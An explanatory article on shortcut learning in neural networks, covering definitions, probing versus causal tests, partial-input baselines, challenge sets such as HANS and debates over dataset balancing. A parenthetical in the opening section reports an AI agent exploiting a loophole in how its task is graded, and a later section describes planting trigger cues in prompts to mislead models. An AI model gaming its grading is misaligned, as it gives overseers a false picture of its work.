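# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and whether pretrained models depend on shortcuts that fail to transfer

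## What a shortcut is, and how it differs from a correlation

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network does well on a test by following a rule that stops working once conditions change. Engineers train a network on many examples, each with its right answer (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and a good score does not show which rule the network has learned. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise, almost perfectly, which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the image. Since pneumonia is more common among some hospitals' patients than others', the network could make a reasonable guess at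 the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, drew such cases together and gave the definition from which later papers commonly start. A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on the usual benchmarks and does not transfer to harder conditions, real use among them. The feature behind such a rule, here the hospital, is a cue: it predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the task is about. A core feature, such as the clouding of an infected lung, belongs to the intended solution and goes on predicting the label when conditions change. (People also say that an AI agent "took a shortcut" when it exploits a loophole in how a task is graded, as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, does of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, but that is a different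 matter.)

Geirhos and colleagues used a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons, to show how shortcuts differ from other rules. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Most conceivable rules fail even on these pictures. For example, "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller set of rules fits the training pictures, but some of these rules merely memorise them and fail on any new picture. A still smaller set also passes an in-distribution test, which uses new pictures drawn in the same way. At least three rules pass this test, based on shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons have fewer because they are smaller). Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures drawn differently, can distinguish these rules. The location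 rule fails when positions are randomised and the pixel-counting rule fails when sizes are randomised, but the shape rule works in both cases.

A plain three-layer network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the label. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature. The shortcut also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned it.

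### The arithmetic of a cue that turns

In a task with two equally common labels, a cue might point to the right label in 95% of examples. A network that follows only the cue would score 95% in distribution. It would score 5% if the test data reversed the correlation, so that the cue pointed to the wrong label 95% of the time, and 50% if the cue were unrelated to the label.

A network can also follow the cue on only some inputs. Suppose it does so on a share *q* of inputs, chosen without regard to whether the cue is right, and on the rest uses a core feature and is always correct. Its accuracy is then 1 − 0.05*q* in distribution and 1 − 0.95*q* after the reversal. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, the benchmark score falls by 5 points and the reversed score by 95. A network that scores 97.5% on the benchmark follows the cue half the time and would get 52.5% on the reversed data. The examples that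 reveal this are already in the original data, in the 5% of cases where cue and label disagree. In training, such examples are counterexamples to the shortcut. In testing, they usually make up the subgroup on which the model does worst. Accuracy on that subgroup (worst-group accuracy) is 1 − *q*, which is 50% for the network that scores 97.5% overall.

The core feature may also be imperfect. If it gives the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut does so 95% of the time, a model that relies on the shortcut will score higher on in-distribution data, and anyone who picks models by benchmark score will pick that model.

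Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured a case of this kind in which the right answer provably does not change. Their model used numerical summaries of a problem to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm was to beat another on it. Both algorithms depend only on which of two candidate solutions is better, not on how much better it is. Stretching the scale of the scores while keeping their order therefore does not affect the algorithms' behaviour, but it changes many of the summaries. On the stretched problems, the model's R², the share of variation in the answer that its predictions account for, dropped from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to summaries that the stretching does not affect had a much lower R² on the original problems, 0.45, but kept the same score on the stretched ones.

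### A formal definition and its rivals

Tanaka and colleagues also state the idea formally. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and call the label *y*. In training, the spurious part carries information about *y* that the core part lacks:

P(*y* | core, spurious) ≠ P(*y* | core)

At deployment it carries none, so that the label is conditionally independent of the spurious part:

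P(*y* | core, spurious) = P(*y* | core)

Shortcut learning means the predictor relies on the spurious part. This definition explains why a shortcut can be the best available rule during training and useless afterwards.

However, the definition misses shortcuts in cases where the core feature completely determines the label, because no cue can then add information and the training condition fails. In the stars and moons example, location adds no information once the shape is known, so the definition does not count it as a spurious feature, even though the network learned it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses a weaker condition that requires only that task and visual cue be statistically dependent in training. It defines a shortcut policy as one in which the cue takes the place of the instruction. The test is to give the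 robot the instruction for one task in a scene that contains the cue for another, and to count how often it attempts the task that goes with the cue. Unlike a drop in accuracy alone, that count separates a shortcut from incompetence.

Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three existing definitions, under which a shortcut feature is one that fails when the data distribution shifts, one whose link with the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can upset. They add their own, which compares two features by the model's errors on pairs of examples where the features conflict. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and accuracy lies strictly between zero and one, some shortcut feature also exists. Their definition seems too broad, since nearly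 any mistake would count as a shortcut under it. The behavioural definition of Geirhos and colleagues is looser, but experiments can check whether a model performs well in distribution and fails out of distribution where the intended rule would have worked.

### Whose intention, and when a cue does harm

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which the data do not contain. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the standard example, photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut cue if the task is to classify the bird, but in the same photographs it is the core feature if the task is to classify birds by habitat, and the plumage becomes the distraction.

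So a cue that never fails in use does no harm. If the pneumonia network had only ever seen patients from the hospitals it trained on, with the same rates of disease, its guesses would have stayed about as good as its test score, though of little use. Its rule was a shortcut because the network was meant to be used elsewhere. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that careful examination showed he relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

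A cue that is right 95% of the time still fails in the other 5%, and those failures may all affect the same group of people. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, give the example of men with breast cancer. Breast cancer is more common in women, so a patient's sex may be useful to a model, and deleting that information could make the model worse. But a model that relies too heavily on sex will miss the cancer in men. An attribute like sex can therefore be both a core feature and a cue, and inspecting the variable won't show where one ends and the other begins.

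### How a network arrives at its rule

Training starts from random initialisation, in which software sets the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to random values whose typical size the engineer chooses. The network then processes some examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The procedure doesn't check whether the network is learning the intended solution, so it can lead to a different rule that also lowers the loss. Which rule the network learns depends on its design, the training data, the loss function and the details of the optimisation.

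Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, and an unembedding, a second list used at the output to score it as a possible next token. In a network trained from scratch, these lists usually start out random, like other weights, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "seven" until training changes that. Layers of computation connect the input to the output, and the numbers they produce for a particular text are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers use attention. At each position in the text, the network computes how much to draw from each of the other positions available to it, and copies information accordingly.

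Pretraining is initial training on a large general dataset. For a language model, that usually means learning to predict the next token of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller dataset for one task. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, call a model a foundation model when its pretraining was broad enough to support reuse across many tasks. Such a model has already learned both core features and cues before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model may rely on either. Evaluations often don't show which. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies of adapted medical models and could confirm independent external validation, a test on data from elsewhere, in only 173.

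### Present in the data, decodable from the network, used for the answer

A cue is a shortcut only if the network's answer depends on it. Dependence is easy to confuse with the cue correlating with the label in the data, or with the cue being readable from the network's activations.

A correlation is a property of a dataset, and it can arise in two ways. It can reflect the world, as when waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, or it can be an accident of collection, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls both spurious correlations and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decision on one. An audit of training data can therefore show which correlations a model could use, but not whether the model uses them.

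To test whether a property of the input is decodable from a network's activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and tries to predict the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining network internals, warns that a successful probe may be detecting information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require.

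To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues did this by deleting a property from a model's representation. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control, since any deletion might do some damage. Activation patching is a gentler method that copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to an image transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing an object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, yet patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe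 recovered little, but patching changed the answer. Whether a probe can recover information therefore does not establish whether the model uses it.

Language models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features and examined a probe for whether a statement is true. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the features on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, while removing features only on the probe's list flipped 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. The unused information can even include the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value with 74% accuracy on trials where the model had given a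 wrong one.

Brown and colleagues separated all three claims in a single set of experiments. They trained networks to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Age was weakly correlated with effusion, averaging 51.3 years among patients who had it and 48.2 among the rest. Age could also be decoded from the network, though poorly. A probe's estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. To test whether the network used age, they added a second output that predicted it and used that output's training signal to strengthen or weaken the age information inside the network. They then checked whether the gap in error rates between older and younger patients changed with the strength of that information.

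It moved strongly on data they had skewed to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, but they found no significant relation on balanced data. Some networks from each group encoded age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would not have distinguished them. Yet the performance of those trained on the skewed data differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data.

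Brown and colleagues found that their skin-disease model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but concluded that an age shortcut was probably not the cause. Two facts had suggested a shortcut: patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. However, when the researchers varied how much age information the model held, the disparity did not change systematically (the correlation was −0.18, which was not statistically significant).

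## Language models tested on partial and altered inputs

Researchers can test an X-ray network on scans from another hospital, but for language models they have mostly had to construct the test conditions themselves, using two methods. The first is a partial-input baseline, a model that gets too little of each example to do the task properly, such as the answer options without the question. If it still scores well above chance, something in the remaining text predicts the answer, so the dataset offers a shortcut. A model that gets the whole input may still do the task as intended. To check, researchers use the second method and build a challenge set, a collection of examples on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

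Most of the early work used natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

### The hypothesis without the premise

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that was false. The workers' wording often gave clues to which kind of hypothesis they were writing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It labelled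 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 52 to 54%, compared with about 35%.

The words that predicted each label came from the ways workers saved effort. The easiest way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep, so "sleeping" predicted contradiction, as did "nobody" and "no". So did "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Workers often made a neutral sentence by adding a detail or a reason, so "tall" and "because" predicted neutral. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field used the words "animals outdoors". Length was also a cue, since half of all hypotheses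 with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar baseline, which is given the hypothesis without the premise, on ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69% on SNLI. The cues differed between datasets. Researchers had built one dataset by replacing words with paraphrases, and bad replacements produced ungrammatical sentences that tended to be labelled "not entailed". In another, the model could predict from the hypothesis alone that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues regarded this as a different kind of bias, because it reflects the world rather than the habits of the people who wrote the data.

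Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that saw both sentences used the same cues. They divided the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the easy examples may also be easier for a model that uses the premise. A model that relied only on the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard examples, but the best model failed about a quarter of them.

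Researchers designed later datasets to contain fewer clues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses over three rounds, each intended to fool a current model. A model given only the hypothesis scored 42.6% on the second round and 41.5% on the third. A full model, given both the premise and the hypothesis, scored hardly better after the same training, at 43.3% and 43.0%. A low score on partial inputs therefore does not guarantee that the full model is doing the task.

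### The options without the question

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, and large language models can exploit it without training on the partial input. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options, with a few solved examples, on three popular benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Meta's LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may have been a cue.

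Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they kept the question but removed everything that distinguished the options, for example by printing the correct answer four times. A model could then find the right letter only if it had seen the item before, and scores stayed at or barely above the baseline. To see whether some options look right on their own, they had models judge each option separately. In most cases this could not account for the full effect, so the models were probably also comparing options. Lastly, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases on ARC, a school science test, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the right option. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

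Reconstructing a missing question is hardly a superficial trick. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models with and without the question. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. All 12 scored well above chance without the question, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and test when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was removed. The team also classified 180 written reasoning traces and found some shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question.

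One test item, which asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, shows how a shallow cue works. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, and the reason in its reasoning trace was that the other objects belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Such traces are only soft evidence of what a model computes, although these were consistent with the model's answers on several checks. Still, models clearly succeed on partial inputs for several reasons, and only some of the methods they use would fail in other conditions.

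### The question without the image

A question about a picture should require the picture, so tests of multimodal models, which accept both text and images, provide an especially clean partial-input baseline. *MMGist* (2026) measured how often language models answered picture questions correctly from the text alone. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects.

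A model can answer questions about images or videos without seeing them because it already has relevant knowledge or because the test has patterns it can use. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated these causes. They divided a test's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been used for scoring. Any improvement over the untrained model's score comes from patterns in the test. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU it did not rise (34.2 before training and 33.6 after), yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the MMMU multiple-choice questions without images, so its success there came mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining.

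More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another test with templated questions, books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them, and a bookcase was never the nearer object in the 42 that involved one. Such patterns can make ordinary training look more successful than it is. When Brown, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions from the VSI-Bench templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Most of the apparent gain in spatial reasoning could therefore come from learning patterns in the generated questions.

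Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four of the strongest models at the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described an image and reasoned from the description, and they did not say that the image was missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Asking a model to guess without the image, which is the usual way to find questions that don't need one, may therefore miss some of them. The team also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the multimodal models, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

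Part of the 70 to 80% of the score that models keep without images is luck. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% on it with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also state that they do not claim models never use images. A correct answer without the image shows that the text was enough, but not that the model ignored the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot show whether a model used the image, and uses the similarity between answers with and without the image as an indirect measure.

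In the same study, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of that fall comes from the selection, because the filter removes lucky guesses along with real shortcuts and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong option. None of the models had answered the remaining questions correctly from the text alone, so a score below chance suggests that guesses from the text still influenced GPT-5.1 when it could see the image.

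Audits from autumn 2026 give a mixed picture, which depends more on how carefully people built the test than on its age:

- The makers of MMStar excluded questions that language models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) nevertheless found that on 20.2% of its 1,500 questions, a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Some of these questions may simply have been too hard either way.
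- In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), some scores barely changed without images and others fell by up to 60 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on multiple-choice questions about volume that had a fixed layout.
- Some benchmarks test whether a model notices that a question has no answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one of them, the text alone separated the unanswerable questions from the rest perfectly, because its makers had created them by deleting options. On a new test designed without such traces, text-only accuracy was 48%, about what guessing gives.
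- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests intuitive visual reasoning with 522 tasks. With the images and videos removed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mainly by guessing right on questions with two possible answers.

A test that one of the most capable models cannot pass blind is therefore possible to build.

### Examples on which the shortcut fails

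Challenge sets test a guess about what a model has learned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, noticed that when all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, the premise usually entails it. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 pairs fit this pattern and 261 are counterexamples. A model could therefore do well with a lexical-overlap heuristic, labeling a pair "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Such a model would wrongly label "The doctor was paid by the actor" as entailing "The doctor paid the actor".

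The team used templates to build a challenge set called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for this heuristic and 10,000 for each of two narrower ones. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs.

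McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained model from Google that they fine-tuned, which scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was not, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%, and BERT got every pair that swapped subject and object wrong. Online workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%).

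The cause seems to have been mainly the training data. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, and the problem largely went away when the team added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. The repair was uneven, however. When they withheld passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis but kept passives that don't, BERT got every example of the withheld type wrong. It had probably learned that passives are never entailed, which is a new shortcut. (Scores on HANS also vary a great deal between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random numbers.)

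A second well-known case is the argument comprehension task. Each item gives a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly"), a reason ("People can choose not to use Google") and two possible linking assumptions, called warrants. In this example, the correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised that BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. They found that the word "not" was a cue. In 64% of items, only one warrant contained "not", and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items. BERT scored 71% when given only the warrants.

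Niven and Kao then made a challenge set by negating each claim, which makes the wrong warrant the right one. The set includes both versions of each item, so every word in the warrants appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score dropped to 53%, and its average to 50%. This drop is much better evidence that BERT relied on cues than the partial-input scores are. From those scores, Niven and Kao had added up small differences between the best runs and inferred that cues explained everything BERT had achieved.

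*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) had come close to this result. It reports that when the task's designers added the reversed items to the training data, their models did no better than guessing. With those items added, the training data no longer contained the cue that was enough to solve much of the original version, but the designers took the failure as a sign that words alone could not solve the task.

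### Larger models and reasoning before the answer

By 2024, the largest models had mostly stopped making BERT's most basic mistake. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled Shortcut Suite, a test that includes samples from HANS and altered versions of MultiNLI. In one version, they added an irrelevant statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. They tested eight models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of these models without solved examples in the prompt. The HANS results cover only the pairs on which the heuristic fails.

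| Model | Reasoning first | Original pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 81.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Pro | no | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
| Gemini Pro | yes | 72.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
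| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 64.7 | 77.3 | 59.3 | 35.3 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | yes | 56.3 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 41.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-4 answered every lexical-overlap counterexample correctly, while LLaMA-2 13B failed almost all the constituent counterexamples when it answered without reasoning first. LLaMA-2 scored 95.9% on constituent pairs where "entailment" was the right answer, so its errors follow the same pattern as BERT's. Reasoning first helped LLaMA-2 a great deal, but it did not help in every case and lowered GPT-4's score on the subsequence pairs by twelve points.

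Yuan and colleagues report that larger models relied on shortcuts more when they did not reason first, but some of their results are hard to interpret. When ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model, saw a few solved examples, it answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. It may simply have preferred that label, since it scored only 35.6% on the original pairs, about what guessing among three labels gives. LLaMA-2 70B provides clearer evidence of shortcut use because, with solved examples in the prompt, it scored 57.8% on the original pairs but between 1.6% and 3.6% on pairs where the heuristics fail.

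These models are all several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Reasoning models are still sensitive to form in some respects, though. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shuffled the order in which problems introduced their variables, without changing the logic, and found that this could change a model's line of reasoning. Order may be acting as a cue, although a different line of reasoning can still lead to the right answer.

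### Cues placed in the prompt

The models tested on HANS learned their shortcut from hundreds of thousands of training examples, but a model can also learn one from a few examples in a prompt. Through in-context learning, large language models can pick up a task from labelled examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a cue in such examples. In a prompt with four labelled film reviews, for instance, they added a meaningless trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to reviews with one label, and then to test reviews with the other label.

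On one set of film reviews, a single-word trigger cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-2 large from 63% to 22%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was following the trigger, not just making more random errors. For OPT-13B, a larger model from Meta, accuracy on another set fell from 96% by 21 points with the trigger word and by 34 points with the trigger sentence. Tang and colleagues also checked that the triggers did little harm by themselves. Accuracy changed by only a few points when the trigger appeared in only the prompt or only the test review. The large drop required the pairing of trigger and label. One trigger among eight examples was enough, and changes of style, such as rewriting the text in Shakespearean English, also worked as triggers.

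The team's best-known claim is that larger models are more susceptible. The results only partly support this. Averaged over four datasets, the word trigger lowered OPT models' scores by 9 points at 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 5 at 2.7 billion, 9 at 6.7 billion and 19 at 13 billion. The average drops with the sentence trigger hardly differ, ranging from 30 to 33 points. The score of GPT-2's smallest version barely fell with the word trigger, but it was only about 50% without the trigger and had little room to fall.

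Whether the models did anything wrong is also debatable. As with the stars and moons, two rules fitted the examples equally well, and only a person's expectation favoured sentiment over the trigger. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that reason at length. It counts a correct answer as shortcut reasoning only if the model answers wrongly without the hint in the prompt. A model that can solve the problem without the hint therefore passes, even if it used the hint.

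### What else can lower a score

A shortcut is only one possible cause of a drop in accuracy on altered inputs. The altered text may be strange, since few people end a sentence with "and green is not red". When Yuan and colleagues inserted repeated phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 85.6% to 67.4%. The negation may explain some of the further drop to 54.3% on the negation set, but the two alterations also differ in length and position. The label may also be open to dispute. One added statement, "and history never change", is not obviously true, so a careful reader could decline to call the whole hypothesis entailed.

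The direction of the errors helps to show whether a model relied on a shortcut or was thrown off by odd wording. Odd wording should push a model towards guessing. On HANS, accuracy instead went to 0% on one kind of sentence and nearly 100% on the other, which requires a rule that links the cue to a particular answer. A fall to somewhere between the original score and chance, like GPT-4's on the negation set, fits either explanation unless most of the wrong answers are the ones the supposed shortcut predicts.

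Contamination is a different problem that affects the original score. A model that has seen a public test during training may do better on it than its ability warrants, and then seem to lose ability when the questions change. This was part of the debate over GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Many models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. This may mean that the models match familiar patterns rather than reason, or that they had seen the original problems, in which case the older scores were too high and the new ones were closer to their real ability. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and a difference of a few points may be chance.

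*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of contamination from Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models scored higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished problems. The gap was larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public examples word for word. Memorisation of this kind also fails to transfer, but it is not a cue in the sense used here, and the remedy is new questions rather than counterexamples.

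### Whether balancing can remove the cues

If cues in the data cause the trouble, an obvious response is to remove them. How far this should go depends on which correlations are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the most radical answer: in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review should carry no information about the verdict by itself, because a competent reader knows that it can appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Formally, if *x* is any word and there are *k* labels, a suitable dataset has

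P(*y* | *x*) = 1/*k*

for every label *y*. All the information then lies in how words combine.

Gardner and colleagues also showed why real data fail this condition. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and that people collecting examples discard a share *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every positive example that remains, 1 − *r* negative ones do, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − *r*)

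If they discard one in five, the probability is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. Once a word with this bias had appeared about 2,000 times, its probability would differ from 50% by five standard errors, a very strict criterion. When the team tested every word in SNLI with a similarly strict criterion, they found many more cues than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to". Models had learned these cues. Given only a strongly correlated word, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, than it did for weakly correlated words.

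Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that removing all such correlations is neither possible nor desirable. Their first argument uses four training phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data satisfy the condition. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" means positive, it will misread "not very good". So the designer would have to balance pairs of words too, and by the same logic triples and longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contain nothing a model could use to learn the task.

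Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that people need these correlations. Most statements leave their context unsaid, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. For example, someone who receives a gift is probably happy. A model that had never learned such defaults would understand less. They would prefer models to learn them, and to ask or abstain when the context is insufficient.

Experience with filtered datasets supports their doubts that balancing can succeed. Gururangan and colleagues had already noted that deleting contradictions that contain "no" leaves a dataset in which "no" points to the other labels. HellaSwag was filtered to remove wrong answers that a model could easily recognise. The best models' scores on it rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two, and when LLaMA-2 was later tested on several benchmarks without the question, it did best on HellaSwag. Filtering can still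 reduce a particular cue. Brown, Yang and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written rules, and their fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful for rating reviews accurately, and object mainly to using it to pass a test of understanding. Their condition works better as a standard for tests than as a rule for building training data. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggested relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets and more on prompts with few or no examples. A year later, Tang and colleagues used planted triggers to show that a few examples can also contain a shortcut.

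### Where frontier models stand

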